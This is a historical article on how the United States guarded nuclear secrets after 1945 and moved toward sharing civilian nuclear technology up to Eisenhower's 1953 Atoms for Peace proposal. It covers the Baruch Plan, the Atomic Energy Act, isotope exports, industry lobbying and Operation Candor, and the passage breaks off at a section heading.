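# Atoms for Peace and the spread of nuclear technology from a state monopoly

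## What the United States kept secret after 1945, and why civilian and military uses overlap

Atoms for Peace was a United States programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. President Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed it to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953, and American agencies and companies then supplied foreign governments with reactors, uranium fuel and training. This reversed a policy dating from 1946, when American law made most nuclear technology federal property or a federal secret and shut out foreigners, including wartime allies. Some of the exported equipment and skills later served weapons programmes, most clearly in India, and historians still disagree about how much difference the sharing made. People who study the governance of artificial intelligence have recently taken an interest in the programme because they face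 a similar question about who should get access to a powerful technology held by a few organisations.

Much of what a country needs for civilian nuclear energy is also needed for a bomb. This physical overlap caused both the secrecy and the later trouble with sharing nuclear technology.

### Fission, uranium and plutonium

Nuclear energy comes from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron (an uncharged particle) strikes a nucleus of the right kind of uranium, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three new neutrons. If, on average, at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself and is called a chain reaction. Reactors and bombs both use this reaction, but a reactor keeps it at a steady rate to produce heat, while in a bomb it multiplies in an instant.

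Natural uranium consists mostly of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight and hardly at all in their chemistry. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, which splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Physicists call material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction fissile material. The two most important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Because uranium-235 occurs naturally only in dilute form and plutonium-239 hardly occurs at all, anyone who wants a bomb has to manufacture the material by one of two routes.

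One route is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 above its natural 0.7 percent. The isotopes are almost alike chemically, so an enrichment plant separates them by their tiny difference in weight, repeating one small step a great many times. The wartime plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of power. Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and uranium with 20 percent or more as highly enriched. Low-enriched uranium is not practical bomb material without further enrichment, but it gives its owner a head start because most of the work of reaching weapons grade comes in the early stages.

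The other route uses a reactor. When a nucleus of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 within days. This happens in any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel, so power stations and weapons reactors both produce heat and plutonium, whichever the operator wants. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste, until someone separates it chemically, a process called reprocessing. Chemistry can separate plutonium from uranium because they are different elements, but it cannot separate the uranium isotopes in enrichment. The radiation from used fuel forces reprocessing operators to work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

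Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore the hard steps. A reactor cannot explode like a bomb, and a country with a reactor but no way to reprocess its fuel has plutonium it cannot use. The country is still closer to being able to build a bomb, and its engineers have learned a good deal. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, written for the State Department, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that much of the development of atomic energy for peace and for bombs is "interchangeable and interdependent".

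How much a reactor helps its owner toward a weapon depends on its type. The early exports were mainly research reactors, small reactors that produce neutrons for experiments, isotopes and training rather than electricity. Many of them use water to slow the neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. Ordinary water, called light water, absorbs so many neutrons that natural uranium cannot keep a chain reaction going in it, so a light-water reactor needs enriched fuel. Heavy water, made with deuterium (a heavier form of hydrogen), absorbs very few neutrons and lets a reactor run on natural uranium.

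A heavy-water reactor makes more plutonium than a light-water reactor for the same amount of heat. Over 99 percent of its fuel is uranium-238, the raw material for plutonium, and heavy water leaves more neutrons free to convert it. Total output also depends on size and running time, so a very small heavy-water reactor makes very little. A light-water research reactor running on highly enriched fuel makes almost none because the fuel contains so little uranium-238, but the fresh fuel could itself be used in a bomb. The buyer of a light-water reactor must keep returning to a supplier with an enrichment plant, while the buyer of a heavy-water reactor can supply its own fuel if it has uranium mines and a fuel workshop. The American government chose heavy-water reactors when it wanted more material for weapons in the early 1950s. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck 1983) records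 five at Savannah River, South Carolina, built to make plutonium and tritium, another weapons material.

### Wartime secrecy and the Smyth Report

The basic physics was known outside the United States from the start. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and laboratories in other countries soon confirmed the result. By March 1939, experiments had shown that each fission released extra neutrons. Many physicists could see from this that a bomb might be possible.

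Scientists were the first to impose secrecy. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces the effort to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at Columbia University, who began asking American, British and French colleagues in February 1939 to hold back papers on fission. He failed that year, partly because of poor communication with the French group and partly because the Americans disagreed among themselves. By June 1940 a committee of scientists was screening papers before publication. It circulated the sensitive ones only to a limited group and promised to publish them later under their original dates. The government had played no part, and an official committee on uranium had declined to set up controls.

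Two of the papers withheld in this period show that a fact of basic science can be worth hiding, at least for a time. One reported that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The other paper was about making a new fissile element, plutonium, from uranium-238. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone differently if its scientists had read either paper. That is speculation, and the German error was luck that nobody could have planned on. Chemists at Berkeley had found plutonium in December 1940, and Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the details were not published until after the war.

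From 1942 the Army ran the bomb project, called the Manhattan Project, and General Leslie Groves enforced a rule that each worker should learn only what his own task required. Then, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), a general account of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it. The book, soon known as the Smyth Report, was written for scientists and engineers, who could then explain the project to their fellow citizens.

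Six of the Smyth Report's thirteen chapters dealt with plutonium and uranium isotope separation, and only one with the bomb. Foreign readers learned which methods of producing fissile material the Americans had pursued on an industrial scale, and that they had succeeded, which is useful to a government deciding what to fund. Smyth left out the working detail, and told Oppenheimer while drafting that he had omitted nearly all numerical values for constants. In *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein finds this odd, because Smyth had first planned to write without regard for secrecy and cut the secret parts once it was settled what they were. Groves wrote in his foreword that the report held all the scientific information the government could safely release, and he threatened anyone who gave out or obtained more with the Espionage Act.

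People have argued ever since about whether the book gave too much away, and some readers at the time accused Smyth of endangering the country. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, he did nearly the reverse, by telling a story about physicists and leaving out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, which had been harder. This is partly right, but a competent reader of the chapters on plutonium and isotope separation is unlikely to have concluded that the bomb was only a matter of physics. Soviet readers were certainly competent. Someone in Moscow had compared the American versions, and the Russian edition contained, word for word, a sentence about an operating problem in the American plutonium reactors that the Americans had cut from their own later printing.

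A smaller episode shows how much outsiders could learn from open sources. A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and sonar during the war but not on the bomb, held seminars to work out the physics behind Smyth's account and turned their notes into a textbook. The child of one of them recalled in a letter to Princeton Alumni Weekly that they submitted it in 1946, that security concerns delayed publication until 1948, and that officials persuaded them to drop one passage on weapon design.

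### The plans for international ownership

If the science was bound to spread, the obvious alternative to secrecy was an international agreement. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research, thought as early as 1944 that other countries could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years, according to F. G. Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project*. In January 1946 the Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee handed the problem to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its physicist. The consultants' report, by Barnard and colleagues, is usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

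The consultants first looked for a system of inspection, then gave up on the idea. If nations promised not to build bombs but kept their own mines, enrichment plants and reactors, inspectors would have to judge what the operators meant to do with the product, because the lawful and forbidden activities look the same until almost the end. A single enrichment plant of the Oak Ridge type would need an estimated 300 inspectors. Good scientists would avoid such dreary police work, and the inspectors would soon fall behind the people they were supposed to watch.

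So Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, own and run the enrichment plants and plutonium-making reactors, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Nations would keep the activities that the consultants classed as safe. This would make violations far easier to detect, since any national uranium mine would break the rules and serve as a warning, whatever its purpose.

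Much then depended on which activities counted as safe and which as dangerous. The consultants classed as safe the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science, and small research reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which is fissile material mixed with something that makes it unsuitable for weapons and takes a sizeable plant to remove. More hesitantly, they added large power reactors using the same kind of fuel, with some supervision. They acknowledged that safe reactors needed fuel that only dangerous plants could make, and that for every kilowatt the safe reactors generated, the dangerous plants would have to generate about one more.

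Denaturing quickly drew doubts. In a press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the Department of State acknowledged them and said that Groves had called together the project's leading scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered. The idea has lasted for uranium, since low-enriched fuel is uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238, but nobody has found an equally dependable diluent for plutonium. The consultants' judgement that small research reactors were safe enough to leave under national control resurfaced when the United States began to export them.

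Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, took the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the international authority and left research reactors open to nations under licence. Baruch thought the public had overestimated denaturing. He also added penalties, warning that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. Punishment therefore had to be swift, and no member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once the system was working.

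Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later by proposing the reverse order, with a treaty banning nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards. He would also have kept the veto. Neither government changed its position much. The commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because the Soviet Union would have vetoed it in the Security Council.

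The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even with a softer text on the veto. *Negotiating International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, says that Soviet diplomats never meant to negotiate seriously, but that American officials considered no concessions on the overall proposal either. Documents from Stalin's own files, which the Wilson Center published in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, complicate this American government account a little. In November 1946 Stalin approved an offer of permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, which went further than the Soviet proposal in June. But he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

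### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

While the diplomats argued, Congress passed a law that adopted for the United States much of what the consultants had proposed for the world. Buck points out that both plans gave a single body the job of developing, producing and controlling atomic energy. President Harry Truman signed the law on 1 August 1946, and on 1 January 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency led by five commissioners, took over the Army's laboratories and plants.

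The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) title to all fissile material in the United States, including any that a private person might later make. The agency could lend the material for research, medicine or licensed uses, but never enough for a bomb. It was also to own all facilities for producing fissile material, except research installations too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

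The law effectively barred private power reactors, although Congress never banned them explicitly. A reactor fuelled with natural or low-enriched uranium makes plutonium, so it was legally a facility for producing fissile material, and the AEC could not license a private activity that produced such material incidentally. A company could run the government's reactors under contract, but it could not build its own nuclear power station and sell the electricity. Before licensing even the uses this rule did not cover, the AEC had to report to the president on their social, economic and international effects, then wait until the report had been before Congress for ninety days in session.

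Congress also barred patents on anything useful solely for producing fissile material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Anyone who made such an invention had sixty days to report it to the AEC. Patents on other nuclear inventions remained valid, but the AEC could let its licensees use them in return for a royalty.

Congress created a category of information, Restricted Data, that had no counterpart elsewhere in American law. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had no connection to the government. Lawyers and officials came to call it "born classified".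 Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it.

An earlier draft, Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945, would have left basic science free and controlled only the related technical information. Quist explains that Congress dropped the distinction because nobody could settle where basic science ended and technical information began, and because news broke in early 1946 of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. The final law still directed the AEC to encourage scientific exchange, but its definitions covered power production as fully as bomb production, so a reactor engineer in private industry had little he could lawfully read.

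Congress placed the tightest restrictions on dealings with foreigners. It forbade the AEC to supply fissile material to any foreign government, or to anyone for use outside American jurisdiction. Americans could not export it themselves or take part, even indirectly, in making it abroad. Congress also banned the exchange of information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until it declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards against military use existed. Britain and Canada got no exemption, although both had contributed to the wartime project. After the Baruch plan failed, there was no prospect of such safeguards, and any real change needed new legislation, which came chiefly in 1954. The ban on foreign supply did not, however, cover the radioactive isotopes that hospitals and laboratories used, and the AEC could license exports of natural uranium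 that it judged harmless.

### What the monopoly consisted of

In March 1946, Barnard and colleagues wrote that the American advantage rested on knowledge and physical facilities, and that the advantage in each would disappear in a different way. The facilities were stockpiles of bombs and fissile material, the plants that made them, and supplies of ore. The knowledge ranged from theory, which a person could pass on in conversation or a written formula, to the practical skill of people who had built and run the plants, which was much harder to pass on. Britain and Canada shared some of the raw materials, the theory and part of the skill, but none of the plants or weapons.

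Theory was the weakest part of this monopoly, because competent scientists everywhere already knew the main findings. In December 1945, a committee of the wartime laboratory heads had recommended that the government release many scientific facts immediately and more later, arguing that prolonged secrecy would slow American research too. Acheson's committee roughly estimated that if the United States disclosed what the United Nations needed to discuss the plan, an industrial country capable of building a bomb in five years might save as much as one year. It would still need the other four for plants, materials and practice. The consultants were more cautious, saying that nobody could estimate the saving reliably without knowing how far a rival had already got.

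The consultants did not know how far the Soviet Union had got, and had written that the situation would change profoundly over the next five to twenty years. About three and a half years later, in early September 1949, an American Air Force unit detected radioactive debris over the Pacific from the first Soviet test. Bush and Conant's estimate had been closer. Soviet spies had obtained far more than the published physics, and nobody can say how long the work would have taken without them, so the test is poor evidence that secrecy achieved nothing. It does show that the skills the consultants had listed could leak as well as the theory.

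Leaked information could not give another country the plants themselves. Starting in October 1950, the AEC spent three billion dollars over three years on new plants, including enrichment works in Kentucky and Ohio. Buck calls this one of the greatest peacetime construction projects the federal government had undertaken. The expansion was for military purposes, but by 1954 it had also left the United States with more uranium than it needed.

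## Pressure from companies, allies and rival suppliers, 1947 to early 1953

A shortage of uranium first brought the American government back to the allies it had cut off. In 1947 American plants depended on ore from the Belgian Congo, and half of that ore was going to Britain under a wartime partnership. The British were stockpiling their half for plants they had not yet built, and they wanted information that would help them build quickly, which the 1946 Act forbade Americans to give.

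### Britain, Belgium and the Congo ore

Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Quebec in 1943 to share technical information, and British officials expected the sharing to continue after the war. Early in 1947 Roger Makins, a British diplomat who helped run the joint buying of uranium, complained to Dean Acheson at the State Department that the Americans would cooperate over ore, where they stood to gain, but not over information, which would help the British. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* (1972), a volume of the AEC's official history, records that Makins suggested two ways round the Act. The Americans could hand over whatever the partners had developed before Truman signed it, or they could treat bomb data as part of the ordinary exchange of defence information. Acheson refused both.

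In May the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, first learned how much ore Britain was getting. A week later Acheson told its members that Roosevelt and Churchill had promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Two senior Republican senators on the committee, Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg, were outraged and wanted Britain to give up its ore in return for American financial aid. George Kennan, who ran the State Department's planning staff, argued that if such a trade became known, the outcry might destroy both the aid and the chance of a uranium agreement. The AEC urgently needed some agreement because it forecast that, without the British stocks and Britain's share of Congo production, its plants could run at only a fraction of capacity.

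By November 1947 the State Department was willing to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act so that the United States could offer help with industrial atomic energy. David Lilienthal, by then chairman of the AEC, feared that reopening the Act would put civilian control at risk. He and the agency's general counsel, Herbert Marks, proposed a way to avoid going to Congress. The Act required the AEC to control Restricted Data so as to "assure the common defense and security", and Marks argued that an exchange with Britain was therefore already lawful if it made the United States safer. Officials agreed less about the purpose of an exchange. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, thought that giving the British information would keep them from building their own plants. Hewlett and Duncan remark that nobody at the meeting suggested that the British might want the information in order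 to build them.

In January 1948 the three governments agreed on a modus vivendi, a working arrangement short of a treaty. Britain gave up its say over the use of the bomb and let the United States have the Congo ore for two years. In return, it received information on a short list of subjects. Cooperation soon broke down, and British plans to make plutonium were one cause of tension. New talks in the autumn of 1949 failed after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, confessed early in 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had been in the British delegation at a conference in Washington in November 1947, where the partners tried to agree on which secrets to release.

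Belgium could bargain with uranium ore from the Congo. In 1944 it had given the United States and Britain first claim on the ore and obtained a promise that it could share in any commercial power they produced from it. In 1947 George Marshall, the Secretary of State, worried that Belgium might give in to pressure to sell elsewhere unless the British and Americans stood together. But nobody was producing commercial power yet, and the promise covered nothing else, so for the time being the two countries could keep buying the ore without giving Belgium any reactor technology.

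### The dispute over isotopes

Foreign scientists made a more modest request, for radioactive isotopes, which the Army began selling in August 1946 but only to American institutions. Creager (2009), in *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*, mentions a British request for a small quantity of phosphorus-32 for biological research that had gone unanswered for over five months. General Groves was willing to fill such orders from Britain and Canada, but the paperwork arrived too late for the Army to ship before the AEC took over.

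The new commissioners then hesitated until August 1947. By midyear they had ninety-six unfilled foreign requests, seventy-three of them for medical research and treatment. An American working in Copenhagen wrote home that European biologists now thought the United States handled science much as Soviet Russia did.

None of the isotopes on offer could directly help anyone build a bomb, but the commissioners worried that foreign scientists would gain experience useful for atomic energy in general, and perhaps for radiological weapons. Lewis Strauss, a financier and reserve admiral on the commission, added that the AEC could not control where a shipment ended up. He argued that if it was unwilling to send isotopes to Russia, it should not let them leave the country at all. His colleagues expected exports to bring goodwill in Europe, useful publications by foreign scientists and some help in bargaining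 for ore. They also expected the applications to provide intelligence. An application would show that a scientist was busy with harmless work, and if a well-known scientist had not applied, someone could find out what that person was doing instead.

On 19 August the commissioners voted four to one for export, with Strauss against. A large Canadian reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, had started up since their last discussion, and the majority wrote that the United States should lead rather than "reluctantly follow the actions of Canada or Britain". The AEC required State Department approval for each country, and recipients had to report twice a year and open their laboratories to visiting scientists of all nations, including Americans. By the end of 1948 the AEC had sent 356 shipments abroad. Sweden was the largest customer, and about nine-tenths of the foreign uses were medical or physiological.

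Strauss had asked for a monthly record of every export, and in the spring of 1949 he found one he could use to argue against them. The AEC had sent a millicurie of radioactive iron to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment for work on heat-resistant steel, which might go into jet engines. Hickenlooper was already pressing for Lilienthal's dismissal, and at public hearings that summer he charged that the shipment broke the Act's ban on exchanging industrial information. He also objected to shipments to Finland, which had a pact with the Soviet Union, and to the laboratory of Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and communist. Strauss told the committee that the real issue was the spread of "knowledge", which blurred the difference between exporting a tracer and revealing secret information. Oppenheimer replied that isotopes were about as useful for military atomic energy as a shovel.

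The AEC continued the exports and in 1951 extended them to industrial users because Britain and Canada already sold to such customers. Within a year of starting its export programme, Harwell was shipping more isotopes abroad than Oak Ridge. Creager attributes the lost business to American restrictions. The restrictions cannot have helped, but the three governments charged similar prices, and the AEC thought shipping costs mattered more. Britain was closer to Western Europe, so it was always likely to supply the region with isotopes that decayed within days.

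### Foreign reactors, foreign bombs and the 1951 amendment

Other countries were also building reactors. Canada's reactor at Chalk River had grown out of the wartime partnership and was started with American agreement, but the Canadians now ran it themselves. French scientists started a small reactor at Châtillon, near Paris, in December 1948. Norway and the Netherlands opened one together at Kjeller, near Oslo, in 1951. About two years earlier, Hickenlooper had objected to sending a millicurie of radioactive iron to the same place. The Norwegians made heavy water, and the Dutch had uranium that they had bought before the war and hidden from the Germans.

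All three reactors used heavy water and natural uranium, so the United States could not stop their builders by withholding enriched fuel. But the French and Norwegian–Dutch reactors were very small, and neither made electricity for sale. A country that wanted a large light-water reactor, or any reactor using highly enriched fuel, still had almost no supplier other than the United States.

The first Soviet test, in 1949, weakened the case for secrecy but did not lead to agreement on sharing. Opponents of isotope exports no longer had a monopoly to protect, but the test also convinced many of them that disloyal scientists had given it away. The test strengthened the military side of the AEC's work as well. Hewlett and Duncan date the decline of the agency's early hopes for peaceful atomic energy from the summer of 1949. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, further increased the demand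 for weapons.

Congress made its first real concession on information on 30 October 1951. Under Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951), the AEC could give another country Restricted Data on refining uranium, developing reactors and producing fissile material, along with the related research. This was a wide range of subjects, since it included both routes to bomb material. The limits were in the procedure:

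- The AEC could not pass on data about the design or manufacture of weapons.
- No country that threatened American security could take part.
- The AEC had to share no more than the purpose required, and had to judge the other country's security standards adequate.
- The president had to decide in writing, after a written recommendation from the National Security Council, that the arrangement would substantially promote American security and not endanger it.
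- The Joint Committee had to have full details for thirty days while Congress was sitting.

The commissioners also had to be unanimous, so although Strauss had left the commission in 1950, any one member who shared his views could have blocked an arrangement. Congress kept its flat ban on exporting fissile material, but allowed Americans to help make such material abroad if the AEC authorised it and the president found no harm to security. An ally could therefore hope to get reactor drawings from the United States, but not the enriched uranium to run the reactor.

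Britain tested its own bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, despite the end of the partnership. Makins had admitted in 1947 that American data would save the British time, money and effort, so the refusal to share it presumably made them spend more of each. The test is weak evidence about what a country could do alone, because British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war.

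### What the companies wanted

Private companies already did much of the work of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In its report on 1950, the AEC told Congress that its programme relied on private contractors probably more than any other in the government. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and Carbide and Carbon Chemicals ran Oak Ridge. These two firms held almost half the value of the AEC's contracts with major companies, according to Time magazine. But they worked for a fee on government property. Someone once called this arrangement an "island of socialism" in a free-enterprise economy, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*.

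In 1948 a committee of businessmen under James Parker, the president of the Detroit Edison power company, told the AEC that secrecy was keeping other firms away. Businessmen often could not find out how to get even basic information, so they could not tell whether there was anything worth investing in. The committee admitted that commercial openings were "limited" compared with those in other fields, but expected industry to find profitable uses if the AEC opened up. An AEC employee retorted that industry was "drooling" to get hold of atomic processes.

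Monsanto, a chemical company that had worked on the wartime project, made the first serious proposal for private nuclear power in the United States. Its executive vice president, Charles Thomas, wanted to build a reactor with private money, fuel it with the AEC's uranium and charge the AEC a fee for turning the uranium into plutonium. The heat, which the government's plutonium reactors wasted, would make steam to generate electricity. Time's *Opening the Door* puts the private capital he needed at $25 million to $40 million. Thomas believed that the plutonium fee would bring the cost of the electricity down to ordinary commercial rates, and that Monsanto could use the power to make chemicals and mine remote phosphate beds in Idaho. He thought the plant could be running in three years. His financial calculations depended on the government's demand for plutonium for bombs.

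In 1951 the AEC invited companies to study such dual-purpose reactors, and four teams responded. Physics Today listed them as Monsanto with Union Electric of Missouri, Dow Chemical with Detroit Edison, Commonwealth Edison with another Illinois utility, and Pacific Gas and Electric with the engineering firm Bechtel. The AEC postponed any further proposals because its technical staff were too busy. The teams gained access to classified information and looked at designs. *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace* (Davis, 2013) describes how the Californian team considered a water-cooled reactor and a sodium-cooled one, each producing 500 megawatts of heat. According to Physics Today's *Industrial Atomic Power* (1952), the AEC accepted an offer from Dow and Detroit Edison in 1952 to go further with a $250,000 programme of study and development.

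A quarter of a million dollars was a cheap way to keep a place in a possible industry, but a power station would cost far more. Before companies risked the larger sum, they wanted to own the reactors and hold ordinary patents on their inventions. But the firms already inside the programme knew far more than everyone else, and could use that lead to patent the important inventions and shut out competitors. *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War*, an engineer's reading of the official history, published on the website What is Nuclear, describes the AEC looking for a way to release the technology without giving some companies an unfair advantage.

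The 1952 election brought political support. Buck finds broad interest in nuclear power in Congress by the end of that year, and Eisenhower, the first Republican president in twenty years, favoured private enterprise. After the election, the AEC's secretary, Roy Snapp, briefed Eisenhower and reminded him that industry could not have a major role unless the law changed. By then, according to the *Official History of the USAEC 1950-60*, Eisenhower had turned to a top secret memorandum from the AEC's chairman about that autumn's weapons tests, in which the United States had set off its first thermonuclear device.

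### The case for waiting

There were good reasons to keep the monopoly, and the oldest was military. In the late 1940s the AEC did not have enough uranium for its weapons, and a power reactor abroad would have taken material and skilled people that the weapons programme needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed even British plants, arguing that they would be nearer to a likely enemy and would tie up stocks of ore. James Conant went further in 1947. He thought industrial development would multiply the installations that had to be controlled, and that the world would be safer if it gave up industrial uses and left the uranium in the ground.

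The economic objection was that the United States had plenty of cheap coal. In 1951 Sumner Pike, an AEC commissioner, doubted that nuclear electricity would ever be cheap enough to sell. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses American reactors, forecasts of energy demand in the early 1950s also gave no reason to hurry. The history attributes the urgency to a fear that Britain, or worse the Soviet Union, would develop civilian nuclear power first. Reactors could bring the United States prestige and influence abroad even if they made little commercial sense at home. In 1953 Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke publicly of a "nuclear power race".

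In March 1953 the AEC sent the National Security Council a report, NSC 145, on developing civilian nuclear power, which the agency now treated as a national objective. But Eisenhower was cutting spending, and the council first cancelled an experimental civilian reactor cooled by sodium and a naval reactor meant for a large ship. On 6 May the AEC asked to continue the naval design as a civilian power plant. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 143d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) shows how uncertain the case was. Strauss, now Eisenhower's special assistant, was sure the reactor would work and said the real problem was the cost of its electricity. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, replied that a reactor that could not compete on cost was not feasible. George Humphrey, the Treasury Secretary, asked whether the government was about to spend $100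 million competing with private industry. Murray warned that without the money "we would have fooled the public" about peaceful uses.

Eisenhower sided with the AEC. The government would spend about $25 million over two years, hoping that private investors would take over before the cost reached $100 million. Meanwhile, the administration would try to amend the Atomic Energy Act to allow them to participate.

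The companies had therefore won the president's support for a new law, though they still could not own a reactor. Foreign scientists had obtained isotopes, partly because Canada and Britain could also supply them. The allies had obtained much less, because their main leverage was ore, which the United States had mostly secured without opening its reactor programme to them. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* records that the council did not adopt a policy on disclosing atomic information to allied countries until 3 December 1953. In spring 1953 it was still illegal to export even enough enriched uranium for a small research reactor.

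## From Operation Candor to the United Nations speech, 1953

The Atoms for Peace speech grew out of a report on the arms race. In April 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked a panel of consultants to rethink American policy in the stalled United Nations disarmament talks. Oppenheimer chaired the panel, and the other members were Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency and two former State Department officials. McGeorge Bundy, then at Harvard, drafted the report. Titled "Armaments and American Policy", it reached Eisenhower in February 1953, a few weeks after he took office.

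### The Oppenheimer panel

The panel saw little prospect of a disarmament agreement. It expected that within five or ten years the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to destroy American society, "no matter how many more we ourselves may have", as Chernus quotes it in *Candor And Korea*. According to Hewlett and Holl in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the panel thought few people understood this, even inside the government, because secrecy had stifled serious discussion.

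The panel's first recommendation was therefore "a policy of candor", under which the government would tell the public how many weapons it had and how fast the number was growing. The consultants did not expect panic, because they thought Americans were too complacent. They also wanted stronger air defences, franker talk with allies and better communication with Moscow. Although their report led to a speech at the United Nations, they advised the United States to withdraw from the disarmament talks there.

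Eisenhower admired the report and made the National Security Council read it, but he valued secrecy for keeping the Russians off balance. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, thought the facts would only frighten people. In May a committee of the council produced a compromise, NSC 151. The government would publish information steadily instead of releasing bits of it under pressure. It would describe the stockpile's destructive power, perhaps as the number of square miles a weapon could devastate, but not the number of weapons. The public would also learn that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of bombs within two years and more than a thousand a few years later.

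On 27 May Eisenhower narrowed this further by ordering officials to speak only of "atomic weapons" and never of thermonuclear ones, even though these had prompted much of the discussion. Five days later the cabinet, the council and the military chiefs watched a top secret film of the first American thermonuclear test, which had destroyed an island. Secrecy also limited what Oppenheimer could write in the journal Foreign Affairs that summer, and he complained that he had to describe the arms race "without revealing anything". He still made the panel's main point, that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would be little comfort once the Russians had their two-thousandth.

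Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the AEC in July, worked quietly against the panel's proposal. He told a White House colleague that he did not object to a presidential speech, only to any comparison of the American and Soviet stockpiles, which the panel had wanted most. He also doubted Oppenheimer's loyalty and had the FBI follow him on a visit to Washington in September.

### Operation Candor and the August test

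C. D. Jackson, who came from Time magazine and had written speeches for Eisenhower in 1952, took on the job of turning the recommendation into a campaign. He called it Operation Candor and consulted friends in advertising. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat* summarises the plan of 22 July, which provided for six fifteen-minute programmes on radio and television and an advertising campaign in newspapers and magazines. At the end the president would ask Americans to support civil defence, buy savings bonds and give blood. By early September the plan had grown to seven programmes, which a press report, *Operation Candor*, called major policy speeches. Allen Dulles and Strauss might estimate on air the size of the Soviet stockpile.

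The campaign's managers wanted the public to accept high military spending and taxes for a very long time. James Lambie, who ran it day to day, told the White House chief of staff that candour was "a mere tool" and that the operation was "largely inspirational". Oppenheimer and the panel had wanted citizens to have the facts so that they could discuss policy, whereas Jackson's staff wanted them to support a policy the government had already chosen.

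Jackson could not write a speech that Eisenhower would deliver, because every draft ended in mass death and the president saw no use in scaring people without offering them a way out. johnw, in *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*, quotes the complaint that the drafts were "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end". The complaint was reasonable, although the panel might have answered that the drafts reflected the actual situation.

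On 8 August the Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, told the Supreme Soviet that the Americans were not alone in having the hydrogen bomb. Four days later American monitors picked up the first signs of a large Soviet explosion. By the evening of 19 August, Air Force scientists had concluded from the debris that it involved both fission and a thermonuclear reaction, and Moscow radio announced the test that night. Newspapers reported that the Russians had tested an H-bomb. Hewlett and Holl think this went beyond the evidence and conclude that the device was not a "true" hydrogen weapon like the American one of 1952. Secrecy made the misunderstanding worse, since even some AEC commissioners apparently did not know what the scientists had deduced.

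Officials then contradicted one another in public. Strauss said in September that the Soviet Union might have started on thermonuclear weapons before the United States did. Wilson put the Soviet programme three or four years behind. The director of defence mobilisation announced that the Russians could deliver the most destructive weapon ever devised on any American target. Meanwhile the plan for the television series leaked, and the White House dropped it. On 7 October Eisenhower ruled that Strauss must clear all official statements on thermonuclear weapons. The next day he told reporters that he would not disclose details of American atomic strength, which ended Candor's most specific proposal, to publish the numbers. Reporters concluded that Candor itself was dead.

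### The uranium pool

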